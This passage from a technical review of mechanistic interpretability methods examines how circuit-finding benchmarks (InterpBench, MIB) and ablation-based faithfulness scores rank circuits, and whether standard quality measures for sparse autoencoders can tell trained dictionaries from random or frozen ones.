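Earlier work had used only the first two. A network can satisfy both while its spare components still influence the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that this often happened in networks trained this way. They trained the strict versions until the networks passed both kinds of swap every time. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified circuit for identifying indirect objects. In that network, each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer, so the known answer doesn't distinguish between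 heads in the same layer.

Swaps and mean ablation both confirmed that only the planted components mattered, but zero ablation did not. The third penalty makes a spare component's effect constant across the task's inputs, but zeroing the component removes that constant.

Gupta and colleagues then ranked search methods by how well they recovered the planted connections. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, clearly beat a method that learns a mask over nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). Neither method was clearly better in an earlier comparison, mostly on hand-made circuits. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, but plain EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from a single gradient, did badly.

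They describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on such small networks won't succeed on large ones. The result for plain EAP weakens this argument. The planted networks had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them to perfect accuracy, so a gradient method might fail on them and still work on an ordinary model.

### Does the better circuit get the better score?

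In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness score separately from the search. They started with ten InterpBench circuits and four published circuits from trained language models, including those for indirect objects, greater-than and docstrings. They then made altered versions of these circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components, while keeping each circuit the same size.

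For every pair of circuits, they computed each circuit's faithfulness as KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the intact model's answer (or, for greater-than, a valid year). They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure. They varied the replacement value for the faithfulness score but always used resampling for the second measure.

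| Circuits compared with each other | Networks | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of a known circuit | Planted | 3.1% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| Altered versions of a published circuit | Trained | 5.7% | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| Results of automatic searches | Planted | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| Results of automatic searches | Trained | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

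When Geng and colleagues compared planted circuits with altered versions, the score computed with resampling misranked at most 9.3% of the pairs in any of the ten networks. A score unrelated to agreement would misrank about half of the pairs that weren't tied.

In one planted network, zero ablation ranked the planted circuit and an altered one in the wrong order in 71.7% of comparisons. In these cases, the circuit with the better score gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit. This probably happened because zeroing the constants in the spare components disrupts even a correct circuit.

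Many of the other misrankings are small. Each circuit ran on every prompt with three resampled inputs, so for tasks with one answer per prompt, each answer accounts for a third of a percentage point. Among altered circuits in trained models, half of the misranked pairs under resampling differed by a point or less, which could easily be chance. But 333 of the 2,879 pairs differed by at least five points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

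The agreement measure also comes from a keep-only test, so it isn't independent evidence of what the intact model does. This matters little for the planted circuits, which agreed with their models on 97–100% of answers. The published docstring circuit agreed on only 34%, and some of the circuits found by search did better. These numbers don't establish which docstring circuit is closest to the real mechanism.

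Geng and colleagues argue that ablation causes misranking by changing the inputs that reach the circuit. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The reversals held on new prompts. However, the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and the ranking of two circuits with similar scores may be easy to reverse. It would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

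In a toy experiment, two subcircuits of a small network matched its output equally well on ordinary, noisy and unusual inputs, so these comparisons gave no reason to prefer one to the other. To distinguish them, the researchers changed the values of nodes inside and outside the subcircuits.

| Where the researchers intervened | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | One subcircuit tracked the network slightly better | Most subcircuits passed |
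| Outside the subcircuit | Both passed | All subcircuits failed |

The average of the four scores favoured one subcircuit, but only one of the tests gave much reason to prefer it. The researchers probably learned little from extreme values inside the subcircuits, because the neurons' outputs level off at high inputs. They weren't fully convinced by the result, and they had no known answer to check it against because nobody had planted either subcircuit.

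### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares search methods on four language models. Its tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the ARC science questions. A method ranks all the components or connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to 50%. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the connections, the two scores are

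CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that perform well, even if they outperform the model. CMD (circuit-model distance) penalises any difference from the model, so lower is better. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 2, CPR would be 2, twice the score of a perfect match, while CMD would be 1, as bad as recovering nothing.

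*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on MIB's private test set for 11 combinations of model and task. The table gives the averages. The last column, from an InterpBench network, is the chance that a planted connection ranks above one outside the circuit.

| Method | Mean CMD | Mean CPR | Recovery of the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
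| Random ranking | 0.72 | – | 0.44 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

The random baseline is very easy to beat, because random circuits with as many as half of the connections seem to recover almost nothing. A ranking would have a CMD of 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing with up to half of the connections, and faithfulness then rose in a straight line to 1 for the whole network. The random rankings have scores close to 0.75.

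The rankings on trained models don't match the ranking on the planted circuit. EAP-IG with varied inputs has the best average on both CMD and CPR, but the worst recovery of the four methods. EAP with mean ablation has the worst averages and the second-best recovery. We can't tell from one small network which method is better, particularly when the scores are this close. But the result doesn't support assuming that the method with the best faithfulness finds the most accurate circuit.

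A method's CMD and CPR can also come from different circuits, so a method that leads on both scores has not necessarily found one circuit that does well on both. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG with varied inputs has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 1.85. The same set of circuits could not produce both, because an average faithfulness of 1.85 is 0.85 away from 1, so CMD would have to be at least 0.85. The high CPR presumably comes from choosing connections with positive effects, and the low CMD from choosing those with large effects in either direction.

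Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods to the shared task, which invited other researchers to improve on the methods above. The method with the best CMD scores resampled the training data and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. The method with the best CPR scores averaged the rankings of several methods. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the first had a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 1.89, and the second had 0.03 and 2.43. The first method did poorly in some cases, such as the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

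A method's settings can affect its score as much as the choice of method. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a version of integrated gradients for ranking nodes averaged 0.29 on a related score, the area under the accuracy curve. Averaging the gradient over 10 steps raised this to 0.47, and 30 steps gave 0.46. A ranking of methods that used the first version would have greatly underrated integrated gradients.

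*Slaying the Hydra* reports that its method beat the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* on CMD, on the damage from removing the circuit, and on specificity. It also criticises both of MIB's area scores for giving small circuits too little weight. Suppose one ranking reaches perfect faithfulness at 1% of the connections and another at 3%, and both have zero faithfulness before that. Their CMD scores are 0.01 and 0.03, which differ by only 0.02 although the second circuit is three times as large. The paper instead measures the area with circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which counts the step from 1% to 2% as much as the step from 50% to 100%. In one example from Qwen3-1.7B, a ranking that recovered the behaviour early scored better on this measure than one that recovered it late and then overshot, but worse on both CPR and CMD.

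### Autoencoders trained on random networks

MIB also found that SAE latents were no better than the ordinary dimensions of a network's activations for locating particular variables. Two other studies tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality would detect a dictionary that had learned nothing useful.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, they asked a language model to describe what activated each of 100 latents. They scored the descriptions by how well the model could use them to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. Descriptions of latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained networks, especially in the larger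 models.

They also ran the trained model with each token's usual vector replaced by a new random one every time the token appeared. Scores fell almost to chance. A random network still gives the word "the" the same starting vector each time, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for a latent to respond only to "the", which makes the latent easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues found one measure that distinguished the trained networks from the random ones. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. This entropy is low if the latent responds to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as latents became less tied to single tokens. Entropy tended to be lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way.

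Random networks are less useful for checking ablation scores. One common score measures how much of a model's performance remains after its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. A random network predicts text very badly even with its original activations, so it has no performance to preserve. Testing an ablation score therefore requires a working model and a bad dictionary.

### Partly random dictionaries

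Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction in activation space. They froze one of the two at its random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In a looser version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

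One of the measures was causal editing. Given the sentence "Paris is in France", the researchers convert the activation for "Paris" into latents, use a learned mask to select which latents to replace with their values from "Tokyo", and convert the result back into an activation. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other facts about the city, such as the language people speak there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

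According to the paper's summary, the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Its detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The table covers one type of SAE in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces, and probing is the accuracy of classifying text with the single best latent.

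| Required cosine with the random start | Share of each direction free to change | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The second column is √(1 − cosine²), the largest component a direction of length 1 can have at right angles to its start. With a limit of 0.80, a latent's direction can be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a useful one. Random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with each other, so a component of 0.6 allows for a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature through its random start.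 Their calculation covers only the random start, so it doesn't show that the direction learned nothing.

An edit that changes nothing also gets a causal-editing score of 0.5, the average of never altering the intended fact and always preserving the others. The fully frozen decoder scored 0.06 above this baseline, and the trained SAE scored 0.22 above it. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so the test could barely distinguish the dictionaries there.

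Statistical tests gave similar results. Across models, layers and types of frozen SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. There were only three training runs of each, so the comparisons without a significant difference don't show that the dictionaries were equally good.

Still, the frozen dictionaries did far better than one might expect. One reason is that the Gemma dictionaries have 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions, and the trained half can learn which random directions to combine. Tests that pick the best latent also give higher scores when there are more candidates. If the accuracy of random latents at spotting a concept averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 73,728 independent latents would be about 4.3 standard deviations above average, with an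 accuracy of roughly 0.7. Causal editing also involves a search, because a learned mask can combine many imperfect latents into one successful edit.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features either. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

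TopK's success on planted features did not predict its result on real activations, where it had no comparable advantage over its frozen versions. Korznikov and colleagues also ran SynthSAEBench, a newer test with correlated artificial features, and TopK came first again.

They recommend training frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE, with several training runs where possible, and reporting the gap between them on each measure. Researchers also need to check how much the activations change, because Noël's comparison with a random dictionary reversed once the size of that change was accounted for.

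### From planted circuits to language models

Planted circuits are more realistic than compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues used ACDC to prune planted, compiled and ordinarily trained networks for the same tasks and compared their accuracy at different levels of pruning. The planted networks resembled the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled ones did.

But these networks lack several of the features that make language models hard to test. Each network does only one task, so researchers can't use it to check whether a score distinguishes a task's own circuit from components that every task needs. The training also discourages backups, because if a spare head took over when the researchers swapped a planted component's activation, the output would not change as the program requires, and the network would be penalized. It would also be penalized if two spare components cancelled each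 other out, because swapping either one alone would change the output. A knock-out test or a mask search that works on these networks may therefore fail on GPT-2 small, which has backup heads and heads that oppose the right answer.

The results of Geng and colleagues suggest the same. Among circuits found by automatic searches, misranking under resampling was about twice as common in trained language models as in planted networks. Some of that gap may come from ties, which count in the total but can't be misranked. In seven of the ten planted networks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model on 100% of answers, so there was often no better circuit that the score could have ranked too low.

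A failure on a planted network can carry over to ordinary models more easily than a success, provided the way the network was built didn't cause it. The problem with zero ablation may well carry over, because ordinary models can also depend on constant outputs. A success would be stronger evidence on a harder benchmark, and Gupta and colleagues suggest making one by planting many circuits in the same network. Researchers could then test specificity against a known answer, and they could test redundancy the same way by deliberately building in backups.
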